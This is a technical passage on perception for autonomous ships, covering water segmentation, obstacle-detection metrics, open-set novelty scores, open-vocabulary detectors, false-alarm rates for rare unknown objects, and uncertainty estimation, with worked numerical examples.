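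The system locates the shoreline the same way. In each image column, it finds the lowest pixel that isn't water and converts its position to a range. Together these ranges outline the open water ahead.

### Counting misses and false alarms near the boat

Small objects hardly affect pixel scores, so the MODS protocol counts obstacles. An obstacle counts as found if the mask covers enough of it (more than 70% of its pixels on LaRS), and each separate obstacle patch on open water counts as a false alarm. A kayak with 65% of its pixels marked is therefore a miss on LaRS, although a ship would still steer around it.

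The protocol scores the shoreline separately. A point on the water's edge counts as correct if the predicted edge lies within 20 pixels above or below it, according to Kiefer and colleagues. This tolerance is generous for distant structures. In the ferry's image, if the predicted edge of a pier 200 metres away were 20 rows too high, the pier would appear to be about 330 metres away and the edge would still count as correct.

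MODS also reports results for the danger zone, the water within 15 metres of the boat, where a missed obstacle leaves little time to react. WaSR's precision was 95.1% over the whole visible water but only 80.3% in the danger zone, where it raised 629 false alarms. Žust and Kristan cut these to 261 with WaSR-T, or about one for every 31 of the 8,175 annotated frames in MODS. The extra frames that WaSR-T uses barely changed recall in the zone, which rose from 96.2% to 96.5%.

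A 15-metre zone suits a small boat, but the Oslo ferry needs 30 metres to stop at 5 knots, so a detector could score well in that zone on obstacles the ferry is already too close to avoid. The ferry's builder should set the boundary at the distance by which the ferry must act, plus some margin. The builder of the 80-metre cargo ship may need 360 metres or more.

Kiefer and colleagues point out that a network can score well on the obstacle count if it labels the entire image as obstacle, because it then finds every real obstacle and produces only one huge false alarm. With five obstacles in the picture, precision is 5/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.91, higher than any real entry's score. The contests therefore rank entries by F1 multiplied by the mean IoU.

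### Finding obstacles with lidar

Lidar can also find objects without naming them, because water reflects little of its light back. *Efficient LiDAR-based In-water Obstacle Detection and Segmentation by Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Jeong and Quattrini Li, 2021) presents a method for this, which Jeong (2024) summarises in *Robust Perception and Navigation of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Challenging Environments*. The method arranges the laser returns as an image, with one row for each elevation angle and one column for each direction. It then groups the returns into objects using a breadth-first search, which spreads from one return to its neighbours, and a form of clustering that merges nearby groups. Merging matters at sea because returns are sparse and unstable, so one boat can easily be split into several groups.

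Jeong's lidar method segmented previously unknown obstacles with a mean IoU of 84.47%, compared with 18.93% to 26.25% for the other methods tested. It took 36 ± 16 milliseconds per scan. Jeong tested it in simulation and on a real boat, with different objects and encounters. The summary does not break the score down by distance, object size or sea state. Jeong argues that methods made for self-driving cars do not transfer directly to water, which probably explains part of the gap. The result is good evidence that lidar segmentation needs to be designed for water, but weaker evidence of how well the method detects swimmers or debris.

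Lidar can miss small objects because its beams spread apart with distance. The 16-beam lidar on the boat that recorded MULTIAQUA has beams 2 degrees apart. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are 1.7 metres apart vertically, so a low kayak can sit between them. A beam is certain to hit a swimmer's head, 0.25 metres high, only within about 7 metres. The boat's pitching moves the beams up and down, so several scans combined are more likely to hit a small object than a single scan.

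Waves cause the opposite error. Lidar sometimes detects the water surface on inland waterways, although Muhovič and Perš describe it as not doing so. *Inland-LOAM* (2025) fits a flat plane to returns from the lower beams, removes the points on that plane and clusters the rest. This would probably also remove a container floating with its top level with the waves.

### What the mask gets wrong

Detectors often mistake reflections, glitter and wakes for obstacles. When the boat in the 2015 tests faced the sun, the model of Kristan and colleagues raised 0.134 false alarms per frame, but none when they ignored the glitter. Low sun was the worst case because it produced one large bright patch that looked nothing like the surrounding water. WaSR performed better but still marked part of a wake as an obstacle. WaSR-T fails when the water is so still that a reflection doesn't ripple.

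More varied training data seems to have changed which conditions are hardest. On LaRS the networks did best in scenes with glitter, fog and wakes, and worst with rain, dirty lenses, and plants or debris in the water. Strong mirror reflections still lowered scores substantially.

Filters can remove false obstacles, but they usually remove some real ones too. *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) compared images containing reflections with copies in which the reflections were painted out, to measure how reflections affect several detectors. Its filter removed 34.64% of the false alarms and 1.65% of the correct detections. At those rates, a detector with 1,000 correct detections and 300 false alarms would lose about 16 correct detections and 104 false alarms. That would be a bad trade if the 16 were swimmers, so a builder should check each lost detection.

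A second camera has a similar drawback. Bovcon and Kristan note that stereo methods work best on obstacles that stick out of the water and fail on flat floating ones, so a system that discards every blob stereo cannot confirm may discard the awash container along with the reflection. A polarisation camera is another possible check, since Muhovič and Perš explain that it can help separate reflections from objects.

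Networks are more likely to miss small and thin objects completely. Žust and colleagues found that networks often labelled buoys, swimmers and animals as water. Žust and Kristan list thin objects and small objects hidden in reflections among the failures of both WaSR versions. A mast or pole a few pixels wide can disappear when the network lowers the image's resolution, even if the hull below it remains. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a survey from November 2026, still lists small objects and false alarms near the horizon as open problems.

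As with object detectors, shrinking the image is part of the cause. WaSR works on images of 512 by 384 pixels, and its evaluation ignored anything smaller than 5 by 5 pixels. When the ferry's image is shrunk to 512 by 384, a swimmer's head is at least five pixels wide only within about 22 metres, which is less than the ferry's stopping distance. One remedy is to run the network on full-resolution crops around the ferry's path.

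Awash containers combine these difficulties because they are flat and waves keep washing over them. LaRS has no class for them, so any in its images would count as "other", and its scores don't separately measure how often a network finds one.

The system can also merge an object with the shore. In the 2015 tests, it detected a surfacing scuba diver as a separate obstacle in one frame and as part of the water's edge in the next. The pixels were correctly marked both times, so a boat that keeps away from everything marked would have avoided the diver. But a planner that treats the shore as fixed would not account for the diver's movement in the second frame.

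The outline of open water can help recover such objects. Suppose a kayak is 200 metres from the ferry and the far bank is 250 metres away. In the image, the kayak's waterline is 50 rows below the level line and the bank's is 40, so the kayak makes a notch 10 rows deep in the water's edge. When the image is shrunk to 384 rows, the notch is less than two rows deep and easy to lose.

### What a class adds

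Detecting an obstacle without classifying it can show where the ship should not go, but applying the collision regulations also requires knowing what the obstacle is. The rules on giving way apply between vessels, not to objects such as logs, and they depend on the type of vessel. A power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing and one restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other should keep its course and speed.

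Keeping clear of every unnamed object is a sensible default, but if the object is a motorboat that has to give way, an early turn by the ship may confuse the boat's skipper, who expects the ship to hold its course.

Knowing what an object is also helps to predict its movement, since a buoy stays put while a kayak moving at 3 knots could be anywhere within 93 metres a minute later. Tracking an unidentified object for several seconds gives its speed and direction, which narrows down where it could go, but only if the range is accurate enough.

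### Running a class-free channel beside a named one

A ship can run a class-free network beside a named-object detector, or use one network for both jobs. The single-network approach, panoptic segmentation, labels every pixel and also outlines and names each object. Mask2Former, the best panoptic network that Žust and colleagues tested in 2023, had a recognition score of 29.7 for individual obstacles. The score rose to 44.6 when they ignored the class, so wrong names caused many of the errors. Rare types were often labelled as the common class "boat/ship".

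About a quarter of the predictions on individual obstacles were void, meaning they had no confident label. When Žust and colleagues counted everything except water and sky as an obstacle, including void, Mask2Former reached an F1 of 71.1, close to KNet's 73.4. A builder should treat void as an obstacle, because ignoring it would mean missing real ones. Whether to classify such an object as unknown is a separate decision.

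With two separate networks, the system matches each detector box to the blobs it overlaps. Four cases can arise.

| Mask | Named-object detector | Likely explanation | What to pass to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Confident box | An ordinary vessel or buoy | The name from the detector, the position from the mask |
| Obstacle | Box below the threshold | A small or unfamiliar craft | An obstacle, with the name only as a hint |
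| Obstacle | No box | Debris, or a reflection or wake | An unnamed obstacle, if it persists |
| Water | Confident box | An object the mask lost, or a false detection | The named object, at the position of the box's lower edge |

The rule in the second row would keep the kayak that a detector scored as a boat at 0.24. Lowering the threshold only where the mask also shows an obstacle lets through far fewer wave crests than lowering it everywhere.

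The third row will contain most of the false alarms. Requiring a blob to appear in three of five successive frames removes brief glitter, and at 10 frames per second the ferry travels only about 1.3 metres during the delay. Radar or lidar can confirm the remaining blobs, but the system should not discard an obstacle because these sensors fail to detect it, since they miss low objects.

The second channel helps less when it misses the same objects as the detector. Suppose the detector misses 40% of kayaks and the mask misses 20%. If the misses were independent, the two together would miss only 8%. If the mask misses only kayaks that the detector also misses, such as dark hulls in shadow, the two together miss 20% and the detector adds only names. The two usually share a camera, so the true figure is probably between 8% and 20%. The builder can measure it by counting the encounters in which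 neither channel reported the object in time. Using a lidar or a thermal camera for the class-free channel should lower that count more than running a second network on the same image, at least within the sensor's range.

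## Recognising objects that belong to no trained class

If a homemade raft drifts across the ferry's bow, the water mask will probably mark it as an obstacle, but the named-object detector may still label it a boat with a score of 0.97. Open-set detection is meant to prevent this by assigning objects to the trained classes where they belong and labelling the rest "unknown". Most methods give each box the detector outputs a novelty score, which should be higher for unfamiliar objects, and label the object unknown when the score passes a threshold.

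### How a detector becomes confidently wrong

The last layer of a detector computes each raw class score as a weighted sum of the object's features, the numbers that earlier layers extract from the image. The raw scores therefore grow roughly in proportion to the features. The kayak in the first example had raw scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gave boat a probability of 0.64. If another craft produced the same features at twice the strength, perhaps because of a brighter hull, its scores would be 6, 4, 2 and 0 and the probability of boat would be 0.86. At three times the strength the probability would be 0.95, although the craft would look no more like a boat than the kayak does.

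Training does not correct this, because it raises the score of the right class on the labelled images. A raft that appears in none of those images does not affect the result. The detector scores such a raft by the features the raft shares with boats, such as a hard edge at the waterline or a person sitting upright.

### One raft and four novelty scores

Suppose the detector's trained classes are boat, buoy and cargo ship. For the raft, it computes raw scores of 5 for boat, 1 for background, and 0 for both buoy and cargo ship. For a motorboat, the scores are 10, 6, 5 and 5, in the same order.

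The simplest novelty score uses the highest class probability:

novelty = 1 − max p_k

The softmax gives both the motorboat and the raft a 0.97 probability of being a boat, because the motorboat's raw scores are each exactly 5 higher than the raft's. Both have a novelty score of 0.03, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

The energy score keeps the overall level that the softmax discards:

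E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_k is the raw score of class k. The motorboat's energy is −10.0 and the raft's is −5.0. Known objects should have strongly negative energies, so a threshold of −7 would flag the raft. Softmax training does not fix the overall level of the raw scores, however, so a gap like this may not appear unless the builder trains for it.

Another approach ignores the class scores and compares features. After training, the builder averages the features of all the training examples of each class and measures how far a new object lies from the nearest average:

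d = min_c ‖f − μ_c‖

where f is the object's feature vector and μ_c the average for class c. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the averages are (6, 2) for boats, (1, 5) for buoys and (9, 8) for cargo ships, a motorboat at (6.6, 2.8) lies 1.0 from the boat average. A raft at (3, −2) lies 5.0 from it and further from the others. If 95% of the training boats lie within 2.5 of their average, the raft stands out.

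Some methods turn that distance into a probability using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how often rare floods occur. They take the examples of each class that lie furthest from its average and fit a Weibull curve to those distances:

w = 1 − exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

The fitted numbers λ and κ set where the curve rises and how steeply. With both equal to 4, w is 0.004 for the motorboat and 0.91 for the raft. The method moves a fraction w of the boat score to a new "unknown" entry. The raft's boat score of 5 becomes 0.4 for boat and 4.6 for unknown, and the softmax gives unknown a probability of 0.94.

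Learned prototypes replace the averages with one point per class that the network adjusts during training. The training pulls each example towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others, so the known classes form tighter groups. The class probabilities come from the distances d_i to the prototypes:

p_i = exp(−d_i) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

If the prototypes lie where the averages did, the raft's distances to them are 5.0, 7.3 and 11.7, and the formula gives boat a probability of 0.91. It shares the weakness of the softmax on raw scores, because it compares the classes only with one another. Adding an "unknown" entry at a fixed distance of 3 solves this, and the probability of unknown is then 0.87 for the raft and 0.12 for the motorboat.

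| Novelty score | Motorboat | Raft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − highest class probability | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Energy | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| Distance to the nearest class average | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Probability of unknown, Weibull curve | about 0 | 0.94 |
| Probability of unknown, prototypes | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The last four scores work well on these numbers because the raft lies far from every class. A raft with an outboard motor might lie close to the boats, and then none of the five scores would flag it.

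### Measuring a novelty score

The usual measure of a novelty score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of unknown objects correctly flagged against the share of known objects wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. Suppose two unknown objects score 0.9 and 0.4, and four known ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The unknown object scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Random scores would give about 50%, and a figure below 50% means that known objects tend to get higher novelty scores than unknown ones.

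False alarms at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of known objects flagged when the threshold is set low enough to flag 95% of the unknown ones. In the small example, catching both unknown objects takes a threshold of 0.4, which also flags one known object in four. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, point out that other researchers use the same name for the share of unknown objects missed when the threshold keeps 95% of the known ones. A builder comparing published FPR95 figures should check which definition applies to each.

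Recall of unknowns is the share of all unknown objects in the images that the system both finds and labels as unknown. It matters more to a ship than AUROC and FPR95, which usually cover only the objects that have a box. If the detector draws boxes around 60 of 100 rafts and the novelty score flags 57 of those, it has flagged 95% of the boxed rafts, but recall is 57%. Finding the rafts without a box is a task for class-free detection.

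### Tests on images from ships and shores

The test by Becktor and colleagues comes closest to the view from a vessel's deck. They built a classifier for GreenHopper, an autonomous ferry meant to cross the Limfjord at Aalborg in Denmark. Its seven classes are red buoys, green buoys, people and kayaks, commercial vessels, leisure craft, sailboats with the sail up, and sailboats with the sail down. The images come from the group's own maritime recordings, a Singapore dataset, online pictures of the Limfjord and general photo collections. The classifier works on cropped pictures of single objects, so the test doesn't show whether a detector would have found those objects.

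They used virtual outlier synthesis to train for a clear gap in energy. The method models each known class as a cloud in feature space, draws artificial points from the sparse edges of the clouds, and trains the network to separate these points from real examples. They also ran the network ten times per picture with random parts switched off. Classification accuracy stayed at about 97%.

| Version | AUROC | Unknowns let through when 95% of knowns pass | Knowns flagged when 95% of unknowns are caught |
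|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 87.6 | 54.7% | 48.6% |
| With invented outliers | 90.5 | 32.3% | 44.2% |
| With invented outliers and ten runs | 92.4 | 30.6% | 39.4% |
| With logit normalisation only | 76.0 | 87.4% | 66.4% |

Logit normalisation, which rescales the raw scores during training, was the most useful addition on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny everyday pictures, but it made results much worse on the ship images. Becktor and colleagues suspect this is because the ship dataset is small and uneven, with few examples of buoys and people on the water. A builder can't rely on general benchmarks to choose a novelty method for use at sea.

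Even the best version wrongly flagged 39% of the known objects as unknown to catch 95% of the unknown ones. The unknown pictures were also easy to tell from the known objects, because they showed textures, house numbers, rooms and landscapes. A raft looks much more like a boat than a house number does, so the figures for real unknown craft would probably be worse.

Funk, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME*, used video filmed from the shore in Singapore. They trained a detector on eight classes, leaving out buoys, and scored each detection with an extreme value model. They show the results as images coloured by novelty and give no numerical results for them. Most detections had some degree of novelty, and in one image most objects scored high, including those of known classes.

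They tested the method on satellite images with 42 known and 18 unknown classes of vehicle, ship and building. Its AUROC was 77.5, compared with 64.6 for class probability. Two of the unknown classes, helicopters and railway tank cars, had a recall of zero because the detector never drew a box around them. With either score, recall was at most 42% for container ships and 12% for oil tankers.

*MarUCOD* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for spotting suspicious objects off a coast. The system was designed for military defence, which suggests a camera watching the sea from land. First, the detector runs with a low threshold so that it draws a box around anything object-like, including a kayak that scores only 0.24 as a boat. A segmentation network then removes the boxes on land, where the low threshold would otherwise pick up many cars and buildings. Finally, bisecting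 K-means sorts the remaining objects into known and unknown. This method needs no labels. It splits the objects' feature vectors into two groups, then splits one of the groups again, and so on.

Grouping has an advantage over one average per class, because the average of a yacht and a rowing boat may resemble neither, whereas two groups can describe both. Yoon and colleagues report a high detection rate with few false positives, better than the baselines they compared. Their first step also gives more objects a box, which addresses a weakness of re-scoring finished boxes. A moored raft that overlaps the quay in the image could still be removed along with the land, although a ferry needs to detect it there.

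### Tests on satellite images

Most of the other maritime work uses overhead images. Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, applied out-of-distribution methods to a vessel classifier, using synthetic overhead images, to see how it would respond to a rare type of ship. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, separated ships from clutter in satellite photographs and found that two newer classifiers rejected unfamiliar images better than OpenMax, the best-known method based on a Weibull curve.

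Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of scores in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. They used satellite radar images from two datasets, FUSARShip (resolution about 1.5 metres) and OpenSARShip (about 20 metres), which both contain cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They removed one type from training and measured how well each score distinguished it from the other types in the test. The table gives the best AUROC among six pretrained networks.

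| Dataset | Unknown type | Highest class probability | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 62.9 | 59.6 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42.1 | 66.3 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 45.8 | 57.9 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4 | 48.0 |

Distance gave the best result in four of the six cases. In three, the class probability did worse than chance, which means the classifier was more confident about the unknown ships than the known ones. But distance also did worse than chance on the tankers in OpenSARShip, after doing best of all on the tankers in FUSARShip. A good result on one unknown type is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will detect another. Choosing the best of six networks for each cell also inflates every score, since a builder would have to choose one network before knowing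 what the unknown object will be.

Open-world detection adds a step in which people label the unknown objects and the detector learns them as new classes. *A Ship Incremental Recognition Framework via Unknown Extraction and Joint Optimization Learning* (2026) tests this on satellite images of ports in 58 countries, with one type of ship held out. For each class, it fits the Weibull curve to the ten training examples furthest from the class average.

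The reported recall of 82% and precision of 52% are not calculated in the usual way. Recall here is the share of unknown ships that the detector located, whatever label it gave them. Precision is the share of those located ships that it labelled unknown. Neither figure counts false alarms on known ships or background, including those set off by clouds and a dock. The published figures fit a test with 51 unknown ships, of which the detector located 42 and labelled 22 as unknown. On those counts, recall falls to 43% if it includes only the ships labelled unknown.

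The comparison with six rival methods is hard to interpret. The best rival assigned 29 unknown ships to known classes, compared with 20 for the new method. But the same formulas imply that another rival, ORE, located about 58 unknown ships, which is more than the test seems to contain.

The unknown step also lowered the detector's average mAP over its 16 known classes from 85.5 to 69.1, if both figures come from the same images. Fitting the curve to five examples per class instead of ten gave 74.5, but the detector then located only 36 of the unknown ships and labelled 15 of them unknown.

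The learning step worked better. Simply retraining on the new class produced a score of 58.0 for that class and cut one old class from 90.9 to 26.0. Limiting how far the network's weights could move and mixing in five stored examples of each old class raised the new class's score to 91.3 and kept that old class at 89.7.

### New waters can look like new objects

Distance scores react to anything that changes the features, including fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar harbour. Awais and colleagues found them much less useful for detecting when a model confuses one known class with another, and concluded that they respond mainly to a change in the data. High novelty across almost an entire image, which Funk and colleagues saw in one case, may therefore indicate new conditions more than new objects.

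Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate two meanings of out-of-distribution: input outside the operational design domain (ODD), and input inside the ODD but outside what the network has learned. A ship's builder needs to keep the two apart. A raft off Hovedøya in July is inside the Oslo ferry's ODD, so the ferry has to cope with it, whereas a storm is outside the ODD and calls for a fallback.

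The builder can partly distinguish a changed scene from an unfamiliar object. If the novelty of every object in view rises at once, the scene has probably changed. If a single object stands out among familiar ones, that object is probably unfamiliar. The builder should also reset the novelty threshold for each permitted port, using recordings of known vessels there. Otherwise a threshold that flags 5% of known vessels in Oslo might flag half of them in Bergen.

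### Detectors that take their classes as text

An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names as text prompts when it runs, so a builder can add "raft" without retraining. One network turns each candidate region of the image into a list of numbers, and another turns each prompt into a list of the same length. Training on a huge set of captioned pictures makes the lists for matching images and text similar. The detector then gives each region the name whose list is closest to the region's own.

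Suppose the prompts are "boat", "buoy" and "cargo ship", and a raft's similarities to them are 0.27, 0.21 and 0.20. Many of these networks multiply the similarities by about 100 before the softmax, which gives "boat" a probability above 0.99. If the builder adds the prompt "raft" and its similarity is 0.31, "raft" gets a probability of 0.98. The detector could already recognise a raft, but only if the prompts included one for it.

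In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested how seven open-vocabulary detectors handle objects missing from their prompts. They ran each detector twice on the everyday photographs of COCO, first with all 80 class names as prompts and then without the names of the objects in the picture, so that every detection in the second run was an error. At a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections from the first run, 5.9% to 21.9% of all the detections above it were correct. The test is harsh because every picture appears once with all its labelled objects missing from the list, but it shows that a large training set does not stop a detector from giving listed class names to unlisted objects.

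Miller and colleagues tried adding related nouns to the list of names given to networks that classify whole images, but this made the networks worse both at naming known objects and at rejecting unknown ones. They also gave detectors meaningless words such as "braxl" as decoys, to attract objects that fitted none of the real names. With 100 decoys, the share of correct detections rose from 5.9% to 27.0% for the detector OV-DETR, while its mAP fell from 43.0 to 40.1. For ViLD, the share fell from 7.5% to 2.7%.

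*Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that the prompt-free versions of the detector YOLOE still have a fixed vocabulary of 4,585 classes.

Few tests use maritime images, and most of those images don't show what a lookout sees. *MarineDet* (2023) found that general open-vocabulary detectors did poorly on underwater pictures until they had further training. *MARIS* (2026), a benchmark for open-vocabulary methods, also uses underwater images. *Popeye* (2024) reports that the detector Grounding DINO reached an AP50 of 33.3 on the satellite images of ShipRSImageNet without extra training. *Designing A Sustainable Marine Debris Clean-up Framework without Human Labels* (2024) gave Grounding DINO a list of objects that included stray logs, fishing nets, lobster buoys and ropes, and found it comparable to human detection on drone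 images. The study used low thresholds of 0.3 and 0.15, which suit a clean-up survey better than a ship that would have to react to every false detection.

The test closest to a ship's view is in *CANSURF* (Aljundi, Elemam and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to have a small surface craft collect floating drinks cans. The team filmed mostly in swimming pools, at distances up to 13 metres. Prompting YOLO-World with "soda can", "beverage can" and other synonyms raised its recall by about 5%, but it still confused cans with other objects and with the background. Grounding DINO performed poorly and processed only 1.9 images per second. An ordinary YOLOv11 trained on the floating cans had an F1 of 0.90 at 133 images per second. That F1 is probably too high, because frames from the same videos appear in both the training and validation sets. The same detector trained on photographs of cans on land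 had an F1 of 0.07.

For a named object, training a detector on a few thousand images still seems to work better than prompting one. Prompts are more useful ashore, where speed matters less, to search recordings for rafts, nets and swimmers that someone can then label. On board, open-vocabulary methods are likely to need much more computing power and respond more slowly, according to *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026), which studies ships in satellite radar images. The paper suggests open-set classification instead when a vessel fits no class.

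### One unknown object in a thousand

Even a good novelty score raises mostly false alarms when unknown objects are rare. Suppose 1 detection in 1,000 is an unknown object, and the score catches 95% of the unknown objects while wrongly flagging 5% of the known ones. Among 100,000 detections, it would flag 95 of the 100 unknown objects and 4,995 of the 99,900 known ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 flags would be correct.

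In general, the share of flags that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of detections that are unknown, r the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The table gives the result for a detection rate of 95%.

| Unknown objects among detections | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
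| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

If 1 in 1,000 objects belongs to no trained class, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1% before half the flags are correct. At the 39% rate that Becktor and colleagues measured on ship images, there would be about 415 false flags for each correct one.

AUROC and FPR95 can hide poor precision when unknown objects are rare because, unlike precision, they don't depend on how common those objects are. In the satellite test by Funk and colleagues, about 1 object in 11 was unknown. The AUROC was 77.5, but the average precision was 12.6%, compared with about 9% for flagging objects at random. A builder should therefore ask for precision measured at a realistic share of unknown objects.

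At these rates, if the Oslo ferry meets 20 objects on each crossing, it will raise about one false alarm per crossing and one correct alarm every 53 crossings. A supervisor ashore who watches many ferries would soon stop checking the alarms.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and a builder can estimate the real rate by labelling a sample of recordings from the route. On a summer canal where 30% of the objects are kayaks, 89% of the unknown-object flags from a detector without a kayak class would be right, but it would be better to give the detector a kayak class.

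### Reducing the false flags

One remedy is to require a flag in three of five frames, as with the water mask. If the frames were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.12% and raise the share of flags that are real to 46%. But if half the false flags come from vessels that look odd in every frame, such as a yellow workboat with a crane, the false alarm rate can't fall below 2.5%, and only about 4% of flags are real. Removing those persistent false flags requires adding such vessels to the training images.

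Radar or lidar helps less here than with the water mask. It can remove flags on reflections, but many false flags will be on real vessels that the detector should have recognised, and radar will detect those too. AIS is more useful, because a flagged object that broadcasts its identity as a cargo ship is no longer unknown. AIS works best in shipping lanes, since few small craft transmit.

A thermal camera with its own classifier provides a second check on the object. If its errors were independent of the first classifier's and the system raised a flag only when both classifiers did, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.25% and the detection rate to 90%, and 27% of flags would be correct. The system must still treat the object as an obstacle when the two classifiers disagree.

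Another option is to flag only objects on the ship's path. If one object in ten lies there, the ferry's false flags drop from one per crossing to one every ten crossings. The share of flags that are real stays at about 2%, because the rule removes real and false flags in the same proportion, but each false flag disrupts the crossing less. The ferry has to avoid whatever is in its path anyway, so the flag only has to make the planner keep a wider distance and stop assuming that the object will hold its course or stay still. The path has to be wide enough to include objects that could move into it. For an unidentified craft 100 metres to the side, that may mean most of the channel.

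Flags on objects off the ship's path are worth recording even if nobody on board sees them. In the earlier example of 100,000 detections, someone ashore would have to look at only the 5,090 flagged pictures, and would find 95 of the 100 unknown objects among them, ready to label for the next version of the detector.

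## Estimating how far to trust a detection

A novelty flag marks an object as unfamiliar, but a planner also needs the probability that the object exists and a measure of how far its true position may be from the estimate. Both depend partly on why the network is uncertain.

### Noise and lack of training

A blurred speck 400 metres ahead might be a buoy or a wave crest. The image has too few pixels to tell, and more training images would not make the speck less ambiguous. Researchers call this aleatoric or data uncertainty. A homemade raft 50 metres ahead may be sharp in the image, but the network has little basis for naming it because nothing like it appeared in training. This is epistemic or model uncertainty, and training on labelled pictures of rafts reduces it. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) notes that total uncertainty is the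 sum of the two.

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, estimated both data and model uncertainty for a detector that finds cars in lidar scans. Data uncertainty depended on a car's distance and how much of it was hidden, while model uncertainty was related to detection accuracy. If the same holds at sea, high model uncertainty at dusk is a reason to collect more dusk recordings, whereas high data uncertainty is a reason to fit a better camera or lower the ship's speed.

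### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of one network, each trained from different random starting weights on differently shuffled data. All of them process every image. The copies tend to agree on objects that resemble the training data and to disagree on others, because nothing in training made them agree there. Entropy measures the spread of a set of class probabilities:

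H(p) = −Σ_k p_k × ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The entropy of the copies' averaged probabilities gives the total uncertainty, and the average of the copies' individual entropies gives the data uncertainty. The difference, called mutual information, gives the model uncertainty. With five copies and only two classes, "boat" and "not a boat", the results for the speck and the raft might look like this.

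| Object | Probability of "boat" from each copy | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred speck | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Raft | 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.348 | 0.345 |

The average probability is 0.5 for both, so a planner that received only the average could not tell them apart.

Dropout gives a cheaper imitation of an ensemble. During training it switches off a random share of the network's neurons at each step, which discourages memorising. In Monte Carlo dropout, the builder leaves it on in use and runs the same image through the network several times. The mean of the T results is the prediction, and their variance indicates model uncertainty:

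μ = (1/T) Σ_t p_t

σ² = (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − μ)²

Few studies have tested these methods aboard a ship or on pictures of what a ship would see. Becktor and colleagues, who built the classifier for the Aalborg ferry, ran it ten times with 10% of its neurons switched off each time. In the version trained with invented outliers, mutual information was about 7.3 times as high for known objects it misclassified as for those it classified correctly. Mutual information was also about 4.5 times as high for unfamiliar images, such as textures and rooms, as for known objects. Five runs were nearly as good as ten at rejecting unfamiliar images. Logit normalisation, which had already hurt novelty detection on the ship pictures, cut the first ratio from 7.3 to about 2.

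The names of the two uncertainties are less settled than the formulas. Becktor and colleagues treat the disagreement between dropout runs as data uncertainty, whereas Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-guided Confidence Evaluation for Semantic Segmentation of Marine Debris*, treat it as model uncertainty, the usual reading, so a builder buying a system that outputs "epistemic uncertainty" should ask which formula it uses.

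Ensembles seem to do better than dropout, though the comparisons come from other fields. On lidar scans, *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020) found ensembles better on every measure it used, and most gains levelled off at eight to ten copies. On medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that dropout improved little beyond 20 to 30 runs and tended to mark large areas as somewhat uncertain rather than locate the errors precisely.

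### Evidence and box variance

Evidential networks need only one run. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K classes. The probabilities and the model uncertainty u follow from the total:

S = Σ_k (e_k + 1)

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S

u = K / S

In an example with the classes boat, buoy, cargo ship and background, a motorboat with evidence of 36 for boat and none for the rest gives S = 40, a boat probability of 0.93 and u = 0.1. A blurred speck with evidence of 18 for boat and 18 for background also has u = 0.1, but boat and background are equally probable. A raft with evidence of 1 for boat and none for the rest gives S = 5, a boat probability of 0.4 and u = 0.8.

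The weak point is that training on known objects doesn't guarantee that a raft will get little evidence, and one with a hull-like edge may get a lot. Jeon and colleagues also note that such networks can be unstable in training and need carefully chosen settings.

Position needs its own estimate. A detector can learn to output a standard deviation σ for each edge of a box beside the edge's predicted position μ. If the true edge lies at x, the training loss is

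L = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

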